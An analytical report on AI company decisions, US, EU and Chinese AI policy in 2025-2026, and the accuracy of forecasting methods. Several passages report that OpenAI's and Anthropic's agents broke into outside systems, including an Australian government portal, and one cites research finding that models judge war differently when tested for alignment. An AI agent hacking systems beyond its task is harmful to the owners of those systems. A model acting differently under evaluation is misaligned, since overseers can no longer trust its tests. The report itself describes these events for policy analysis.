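The dates also suggest that the market fall did not cause the calls for slower AI progress, which Amodei and Pachocki made while AI shares were still rising. Amodei made his on 12 September, more than three weeks before the Nasdaq's peak. His first stated concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

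Amodei denied that an incident, or a credible concern about one, had caused the delay. If that is true, no new accident triggered it, but the break-ins could still have made Anthropic want higher standards before training a stronger model. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This gave the company another non-financial reason to worry about losing control of the pace.

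The election is harder to rule out as a cause of the delay. Amodei's essay came less than four weeks after the Democrats won Congress, which gave Anthropic more reason to expect new rules. The essay sets out five principles for a law, including mandatory testing and limits on the pace of AI. Anthropic had also told investors that an accident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Still, Amodei had supported regulation since at least 2023, and no law required the delay. The election probably affected the timing and content of the essay more than the decision to postpone training.

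Anthropic was also in a strong enough commercial position to wait. It had announced two new models on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, so it had new products to sell, and many users considered its models the best available. A short delay from a strong position is consistent with its policy of February 2026, in which it had promised to delay only when it had a significant lead. A company with OpenAI's losses might not have waited.

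Caution is therefore the best explanation of the delay, though Anthropic's strong position and perhaps the election also contributed. If Anthropic starts training in January without clearly improving security, or just after a rival releases a better model, competition will look more important than it does now. A further delay after a rival's release would be much stronger evidence of caution, because Anthropic would have more to lose by waiting.

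### Washington and the industry

The American government did little to help AI companies while their shares fell. Its proposed tariffs on imports from 14 trading partners pushed AI shares down further on 25 November. Inflation rose in October, which made it harder for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. The Los Angeles Times' account of early December mentions congressional hearings and lawmakers drafting new rules, but no public money for struggling companies.

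President Trump intervened for Nvidia. After he spoke to the company's board, Huang returned as chief executive in late November and testified before Congress within days. Trump also continued to oppose some forms of regulation. On 19 November The Standard reported that he had said the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, two weeks after an election that many investors had interpreted as a vote against the industry.

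Public institutions elsewhere mostly issued warnings. The European Central Bank said the industry's debts were hard to assess because AI companies had shared owners and commitments to each other. The International Monetary Fund feared that share prices could fall at the same time as borrowers missed debt payments and promised revenue failed to arrive. If that happens, governments may have to choose between rescuing lenders and letting data-centre companies collapse, but the six-week fall in shares had not yet forced that choice.

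State and local governments could act sooner than Washington. In November, voters approved local measures to restrict data centres, and Democrats won the governorships of several states important to the construction boom, including Texas. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Hearings and state laws will therefore probably come before a strict federal law, unless Trump changes his mind, perhaps because of another accident.

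## The European Union, China and the United States in 2025 and 2026

The fall in AI shares is too recent to have changed much law, but older pressures had already shaped AI policy for years. The European Union (EU)'s economy was growing slowly. China's growth had slowed, and its companies could not freely buy the best American chips. The US government feared that China would overtake it in AI. If pressure simply made governments more willing to take risks, we would expect all three to have loosened their rules, spent more on AI and treated their rivals more harshly.

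### Slow growth in Europe

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report on the EU's economy for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. According to its foreword, real disposable income per person had grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000, and for most of that time Europeans had seen slowing growth as "an inconvenience but not a calamity".

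The EU passed its main law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024, after more than two decades of slow growth. Slow growth alone can't explain why the EU began to loosen the law a year later. European leaders had raised their aspiration level, so results they had tolerated for years began to look like failure.

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025), Draghi's report warned that excessive regulation could hurt European companies and pointed to unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's privacy law. In January 2025, the European Commission took up his theme in *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025), which called on Europe to act at once to regain its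 competitiveness.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", on the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). That September, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. He said the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. But he did not reject the whole law, and said its first rules had caused no major complications.

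The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

### What the Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and the member states' governments rewrote parts of the Commission's proposal, usually to make it stricter.

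| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | Start date tied to the availability of standards | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Start date tied to the availability of standards | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission must encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
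| Registering systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk, though used in high-risk areas | Required | Dropped | Required, with less information |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

The delays are 16 and 12 months, shorter than the two years companies had wanted, but they will have some permanent effects. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The delays give companies more time to qualify for this exemption.

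The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, which will keep some systems out of the high-risk category, and moves AI in machinery under the EU's separate machinery law. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the machinery change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is a weak source for this claim, though Germany's large machinery industry would have given him a motive.

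Other provisions are stricter than before, giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to inspect companies and fine them. The duties on developers of general-purpose models already applied, and the Omnibus did not postpone them, so it gave more relief to a company selling recruitment software than to a developer like OpenAI. The National Law Review therefore calls it a mistake to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation.

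The ban on sexual images probably had little to do with the economy. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026, while lawmakers were considering the proposal. A visible harm led to tighter controls while the commercial pressure continued, as also happened at OpenAI and Anthropic after the July break-ins.

### Competitiveness as the official reason

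The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) opens with a promise to strengthen the EU's competitiveness, but the specific reason it gives for the delay is that technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The standards give companies a recognised way to show that they comply.

EU lawmakers justify the final law almost entirely on practical grounds. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) begins with 47 recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the law. Only one mentions competitiveness, and it concerns companies whose products fall under two sets of rules. The recital on the new dates cites missing standards and authorities, and the resulting costs.

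The standards were late, so some delay might have happened in a booming economy too. But lawmakers could have kept the deadline and accepted other evidence of compliance. Economic pressure probably explains why they chose the delay companies had asked for. President Trump had also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies, which gave the EU another reason to loosen its rules.

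The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would save between €297 million and €433 million, too little to do much for growth. Draghi, citing the European Central Bank, said Europe needed nearly €1,200 billion of investment a year, and the higher estimate is less than 0.04% of that. The economic case for the Omnibus therefore depends on whether simpler rules encourage innovation, an effect the Commission did not quantify. It carried out no impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

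By September 2025 a forecaster had good reason to expect a delay, because the standards were late and both Draghi and leading companies had publicly asked for one. The new ban would have been much harder to predict.

### American chip controls and their aims

The United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and to the machines that make them, in October 2022. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning behind such controls. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was predicting that controls would widen the gap, not that China would give up.

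In December 2024, Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department ran the export controls, told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that American investment mattered more.

A month later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model on several tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the United States did not ban until October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence of a gap in the first rules than of how the controls perform without that gap, although many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

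The controls probably slowed China, but nobody can say by how much, because smuggling, stockpiles and changes to the rules obscure their effect. Chips also seem to be only part of the explanation. By Draghi's figures, the EU, which could buy American chips freely, produced three large models in a year when China produced 15.

### How China responded

China wanted to make its own chips long before the US export controls of 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and made self-sufficiency a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. The controls seem to have made this goal more urgent. In May 2024 China launched a third phase of the fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, slightly more than the first two phases combined.

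In 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell some less powerful chips to China again, but Chinese regulators discouraged leading companies from buying them. This is the best evidence that the export controls hardened China's aims, because a government that cared only about catching up quickly would have welcomed the chips. China accepted slower progress in the short term to protect the market for its own chip makers. The controls therefore probably both slowed China's developers and strengthened its determination to do without American suppliers. Lifting the controls might not weaken that determination.

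Slower growth is a more likely motive for "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI through industry, health care, government and daily life. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target for new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China needs higher productivity because its workforce is shrinking, and using cheap models in factories may raise productivity sooner than racing to build the most advanced model. But the government promoted new technology in much the same way when growth was faster, so it might have adopted a similar policy anyway.

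Chinese developers also released many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company short of chips has reason to do this, because users supply their own computing power. Releasing the weights can also win customers abroad who might not trust a Chinese online service. The chip shortage can't be the whole reason, since Meta released open-weight models when it had plenty of chips. The AI Plus policy encourages open-source development, but the companies had started releasing these models before the government adopted it.

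While promoting AI, China also regulated it more strictly. Binding rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. A draft published in December 2025 would have required providers to warn users who seemed to be growing dependent and to have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. The Communist Party has long supervised what people see and say online, and it had reason to worry about the effect of companion chatbots on children. Slow growth and chip controls don't explain the rules. A forecast that China would remove every obstacle to its AI companies would have been wrong, although the draft gave forecasters about six months' warning.

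### The Shenzhen summit

China was fairly restrained towards the United States in November 2026, despite a new US export control. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company concerned is headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

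Two days later Xi Jinping met President Trump at Shenzhen airport and embraced him. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thought China was courting Trump because it needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Xi could still retaliate, because China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

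China's response differs from Japan's response to the loss of American oil in 1941, and from what a forecaster would expect based on Beckley's theory of peaking powers. China can hope to make better chips itself, whereas Japan had almost no oil. Trump also gave Xi some reason to wait by suggesting that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

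### Washington's refusal of binding limits

Trump began removing limits on AI as soon as he returned to office in January 2025, revoking an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. He usually justified this policy by citing rivalry with China. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

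Ideology explains Trump's opposition to strict AI rules at least as well as rivalry with China does. In his first weeks back in office, he ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. That order covered industries in which China is no threat, so he would probably have opposed strict AI rules even without a race.

Some in the AI industry also lobbied against strict state rules. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed such rules. But OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September 2026.

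Rivalry only partly explains American chip policy. It fits the rule of November 2026 but not Trump's decisions to let Nvidia sell China some of its chips. In August 2025, after Nvidia had lobbied hard for such sales, he agreed to them in return for 15% of the revenue. His officials also disagreed with one another. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain chips. Trump put off tougher limits, saying he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there".

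### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and sets out four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
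- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and oversees the repairs.

The Accord creates no new legal requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no government auditor and no common method of testing. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and the public could not easily compare companies' results. An outside auditor is more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the regulator, but would still depend on the company for access and probably for payment.

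Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the Accord's terms amounted to pressing ahead, staying optimistic and policing oneself. But ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that, under the Accord, some provisions might later become law.

The timing suggests that accidents did more than rivalry to bring about the Accord. It followed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and it specifically covers unintended hacking. Rivalry helps to explain why Trump chose a voluntary agreement, but he could just as easily have used it to justify having none.

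### The dialogue with China

Four days before the signing, the United States had agreed to discuss the same dangers with China, its main rival. Officials from the two countries first discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced both, along with another round of talks in November.

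A US-China channel for AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, China might mistake it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this possibility after OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. But the channel's value depends on details the two governments had not made public. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who will answer in each country.

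The talks continued despite the new chip rule. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment is hard to verify because a foreign government can't see how an army's software reaches a recommendation.

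Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump was willing to talk with China because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If Chan is right, forecasts should take into account how far ahead the president believes the United States is, since perceptions also mattered in the scare over Japan's Fifth Generation project. A Chinese breakthrough might end the talks, but it could also make an American president more eager for limits on both countries. Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

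### Comparing the three governments

The table compares what each government did on three dimensions. Looser rules count as aggressive because they accept more risk from AI.

| Government | Domestic rules | Industrial support | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mostly aggressive: delayed high-risk duties, but a new ban and stronger central supervision | Aggressive: plans for at least five AI "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips | Cautious: accepted a trade deal largely on American terms |
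| China | Cautious on human-like services | Aggressive: more money for chips, and AI Plus | Mostly cautious in November 2026, with threats in reserve |
| United States | Aggressive: no binding federal limits, softened by a voluntary accord | Aggressive: took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025 | Both: new chip controls and continued talks on AI |

A prediction of "aggression" from all three would have been right about industrial support, wrong about Chinese regulation, and neither right nor wrong about American policy towards China. Even the correct prediction about industrial support is weak evidence that pressure caused that support, because governments with healthier economies were also spending on AI during the boom, and China's chip fund predates both the American controls and the current race.

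The reasons governments gave also don't always show why they acted. The EU cited competitiveness when it proposed the delay, but when it adopted the delay it mostly cited late standards, and companies had lobbied for the change. Trump cited China, but his general dislike of regulation would also explain his domestic policy. China's rules on companion chatbots are best explained as social control and consumer protection.

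Elections also make American policy harder to forecast. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen argues that the Republicans' losses in November gave Trump a reason to seek a deal with China on farm goods. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027. Forecasters should ask separately whether the United States will tighten chip controls again by then and whether the AI talks will continue, because in November it tightened controls in the same week that the talks went on.

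## How such forecasts are made, and how accurate they have been

To forecast whether the US government will tighten its chip controls by January, a forecaster could ask an expert, look for similar cases, have people act out the decision, or build a statistical model. Researchers have tested all of these methods against real events. Hardly any of those events were decisions by AI companies, so the results are only a rough guide to how well the methods would predict such decisions.

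### Expert judgement

The simplest method, known as unaided judgement, is to ask someone who knows the subject and accept the answer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), using more than 80,000 forecasts collected from 284 experts over about two decades. The experts typically forecast whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. They did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on several, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that rest on a single theory, such as that losses always make companies take bigger risks.

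In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices about eight real conflicts, including a strike, a takeover battle and a dispute that had brought two countries close to war. The experts were little more accurate than the novices. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of the experts' high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of their low-confidence ones.

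### Reasoning by analogy

Experts often forecast by comparing the present with one past event. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders did this when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Many of them concluded from the Korean War that North Vietnam was an outside aggressor, that the stakes were high, and that American troops could save the South. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War as American troops approached its border. Khong argues that this is why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over an all-out attack on the North.

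George Ball, a senior State Department official, preferred a comparison with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated France in 1954. His colleagues answered that France had been a colonial power and the United States was not.

Khong argues that people choose the comparison that comes to mind most easily, often an event they lived through, because it looks similar on the surface. They then interpret new information to fit it, and keep using it even after someone has pointed out the differences. Korea and Vietnam both had a communist north and an American ally in the south. But many of those fighting South Vietnam's government were southerners, and that government was much weaker than South Korea's. Sceptics reply that leaders choose a policy first and look for a comparison to justify it later. Khong answers that officials used the same comparisons in private, and that the comparison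 with Korea helps explain why they picked one military option over another.

Analysts of AI reason in the same way. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". As a forecast, the comparison would imply a response on the scale of 1958, when Congress created NASA, but Congress created no equivalent in the year after R1.

### Structured analogies

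Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to stop experts from settling on the first case they think of. An organiser describes the situation and lists its possible outcomes. Several experts, preferably at least five, each recall as many similar cases as they can. They rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and say which listed outcome it points to. The organiser then forecasts by a fixed rule, taking the outcome each expert chose for their most similar case.

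Asking how similar projects turned out can make a large difference to a forecast, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman once saw. He was on a team that was designing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When he asked the most experienced member about similar teams, the man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had ignored this in his own estimate. The project took eight years.

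Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested the procedure on the same eight conflicts, disguised so that experts would not recognise them. Forecasts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts and 28% for picking an outcome at random. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), gives the same figures. Experts who recalled at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

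The fixed rule seems to have helped. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of those forecasts were right. The rule was right 45% of the time when applied to the same experts' analogies.

The evidence for the method as a whole is weaker than the averages suggest. Green and Armstrong tested only whether analogies improved accuracy, and found a 4% probability that a gain this large would arise by chance. A test that also allowed for analogies reducing accuracy would roughly double that figure, putting it above the usual 5% threshold. They also did not randomly assign experts to the two methods. Structured analogies took more work, so the experts who completed the task may have been more diligent.

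A later study, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), found a smaller gain. In it, 55 experts forecast how many people would use two government schemes in an EU country, one of which subsidised laptops for students. Experts who used a simplified form of structured analogies were 8.4% more accurate than unaided experts. Those using analogies made the final forecasts themselves instead of applying the fixed rule, which may be why they gained so little.

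Ten other experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They improved on unaided judgement by 27%. Five more experts discussed the questions over dinner and improved on unaided judgement by 54.4%. Their result may have been luck, because they were a single group answering five questions, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

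### Role-play

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) had groups of people, mostly students, act out a conflict, and used each group's decision as a forecast. Each participant received one role, such as a union negotiator or a finance director, and read a short description of the dispute. The participants then negotiated in character until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour.

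*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) extended the comparison to eight conflicts. The table combines its results with those for structured analogies and shows the percentage of forecasts that were right.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided novices | Unaided experts | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
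| Artists occupy a gallery to demand public money | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Sports players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Manufacturer proposes selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Manufacturer considers costly new plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
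| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses threaten further strikes | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method for seven of the eight conflicts, and the most common role-play result was correct for seven of the eight. Before seeing such results, 77 people interested in conflicts expected game theorists to be right 50% of the time and novice role-players 40%.

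The conflict most like the choices facing AI companies came from a real decision at British Steel, where managers under political pressure had to choose whether to buy none, one or two new plants that used an expensive new technology. They bought two, and 10 of the 17 role-playing groups did the same. Forecasts from structured analogies were barely more accurate than chance, and those from game theorists were less accurate than chance.

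Acting out a conflict seems to improve forecasts more than thinking about the other side's point of view. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked naval postgraduates and other students to think through how each party would see the situation, and found that this did not improve accuracy. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time.

Managers may not believe the result of a role-play. In 1999 the New Zealand government divided its state electricity generator into three competing companies. Contact Energy, a private rival, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies to see how the new market would work. The outcome was so different from what they expected that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

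Other researchers objected that Green's first conflicts might not have suited game theory. He then added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy on these rose to 39%, but role-players reached 63%. However, only 21 of the 558 game theorists he originally invited had taken part, and there is no evidence that they built formal models. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the possible outcomes after the conflict was over, so they knew to include the actual outcome. A forecaster of a live dispute might omit it. Nearly all the evidence comes from Green, Armstrong and their colleagues, so a large independent test would be valuable.

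In *Role playing*, Armstrong (2001) concludes that the method works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. A negotiation between an AI developer and its main investor after a funding shock would fit that description, but Boeing's reliance on a single sensor would not, because nobody negotiated over it.

### Statistical models of conflict

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS) forecasts deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run it and update its forecasts every month. They train its models on past data, including earlier fighting, fighting in neighbouring countries, population, the economy and political institutions.

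A model that forecasts armed conflict has to do better than the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. This is hard because most peaceful countries stay peaceful and most wars continue. In 2020, ViEWS invited other researchers to compete at predicting changes in the number of deaths from conflict, and on some measures few entries clearly beat a forecast of no change.

New wars are the hardest to predict. Suppose 150 countries are at peace and three of them will be at war within a year. A forecast of "no change" for every country would be right for 98% of them but miss every new war. A good model might identify 15 countries as high-risk, including two of the three that will be at war. That could help an aid agency decide where to store food, but 13 of the 15 warnings would be false alarms.

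There are too few AI developers, with too short a history, to train a similar model on them, but the comparison with "no change" is still useful. A forecaster who predicts that a developer will cut its testing after a bad quarter should first check how often the developer changes its testing at all.

### War games

In a war game, teams play governments or armed forces, and umpires decide what happens after each move. In 1964 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games called Sigma, in which officials and officers played the governments in Washington and Hanoi. In the games, bombing did not make North Vietnam give up, and the American team kept sending more forces. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, played in the second game and supported the real bombing campaign the next year, which failed in much the same way. People remember Sigma because it was right, so its success is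 weak evidence of how often war games are right.

In Intelligence Rising, a simulation game about AI, players lead AI companies and governments through several imagined years of competition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It describes how races created instability and how the international agreements that players reached later came under strain.

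The results of these games depend partly on rules the designers choose, such as how fast AI improves and how much a team loses by working on safety. Different rules could produce more racing or less. The games are also about a future that hasn't happened, so nobody can yet count how many of them were right. They are better for discovering moves a forecaster had not considered than for estimating how likely each move is.

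### Language models in place of leaders

A language model can play a leader thousands of times for little money. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a language model chose actions for each of eight nations from a fixed list over 14 simulated days. Another language model wrote the consequences after each turn. An error in either model's output could affect every later turn.

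*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler game, in which each player either attacks or does nothing and the game ends at the first attack. Some models attacked much more often than others. But adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points after allowing for differences between models, and the main results held when the researchers left out any one model. A forecaster might therefore learn more from how the models respond to a change in the situation than from how often they attack, though real leaders might respond differently.

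*Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that language models behaved differently from human experts in war games. The AI race experiment found differences too. According to *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), models' views of war also change when researchers test their alignment. A simulation that resembles a safety test may therefore produce misleading answers.

### Forecasting panels

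In a forecasting panel, many people give probabilities and can revise them as news arrives, and the organizers combine the results. From 2011 to 2015 the research agency of the American intelligence services ran a tournament with hundreds of questions, many of them about governments, such as whether the European Union would make Serbia an official candidate for membership by the end of 2011. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, trained its volunteers, put some in groups, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with good records. Its best forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, generally stayed accurate in later years.

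These forecasters did much better than the experts in Tetlock's earlier study partly because they had easier questions. Most questions closed within a year, and the forecasters could update their answers until then.

Superforecasters can underestimate how quickly AI will improve. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. Companies respond to what their models can do, so forecasters who misjudge the technology may also misjudge how companies will act.

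Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus also host questions about AI companies. Forecasts of release dates are easy to check because releases are public, but outsiders may never learn whether a company shortened its testing. A panel with an excellent record on release dates could therefore be much worse at forecasting safety work without anyone finding out.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the question is whether a named developer will postpone a major training run within six months of a funding shock. Two strangers should be able to settle it in the same way, so it needs definitions such as these:

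- A funding shock is a fall of at least 25% in the developer's valuation, or a funding round that raises at least a third less than the developer sought.
- A major training run is one that the developer expects to use more computing power than any run it has completed.
- A postponement is a delay of at least 30 days from a start date that the developer had stated or that two major news organisations had reported.
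- The six months begin when the shock becomes public. If no public evidence of a postponement has appeared by the end, the answer is no.

Anthropic's training delay in late 2026 shows why the first definition matters. The delay was long enough to count, but Anthropic had just raised plenty of money, so under these rules a fall in other companies' shares would not have been a funding shock for it. The definitions also don't consider motive, so a delay would count even if the developer couldn't pay for electricity and had become no more careful.

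The next step is to estimate a base rate. Suppose developers postponed a major training run in 20% of ordinary six-month periods. The base rate must exclude periods after funding shocks, because it would otherwise already include the shock's effect.

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the shock doubles the odds, they become 0.5, and the probability is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. If it halves them, they become 0.125, and the probability is 0.125 / 1.125, or 11%.

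Theories disagree about whether a shock raises or lowers the odds, partly because directors may focus either on survival or on a missed target. If the base rate is 20%, doubling the odds gives 33% and halving them gives 11%. A forecaster who finds the two equally likely should average them and say 22%, close to the base rate. One who is 60% confident that the shock doubles the odds should say 24%, so only a forecaster with a strong opinion about the direction should move far from the base rate.

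### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the developer postpones | Score if it does not |
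|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 33% | 0.44 | 0.11 |

A single score is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance will get a poor score of 0.64 one time in five, even if 20% is exactly right. Measuring skill requires an average over many questions and a benchmark to compare it with.

Suppose funding shocks double the odds of an outcome for half of all developers, making its probability 33%, and halve the odds for the rest, making it 11%. A forecaster who can't tell the two groups apart and always says 22% will have an average Brier score of 0.173, where lower is better. One who says 33% or 11% will average 0.160 if always right about the direction and 0.210 if always wrong. Compared with saying 22%, getting the direction wrong raises the average score three times as much as getting it right lowers it, so this forecaster must be right more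 than 75% of the time to do better.

A forecast of "no change" is hard for conflict models to beat on the Brier score. In the example of 150 peaceful countries, giving every country a 0% chance of war scores 0.020. The model that catches two of the three new wars scores only slightly better, at 0.018, even if it gives each group of countries the right probability. The model is much more useful to an aid agency than this small difference suggests.

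### Why these forecasts are hard to test

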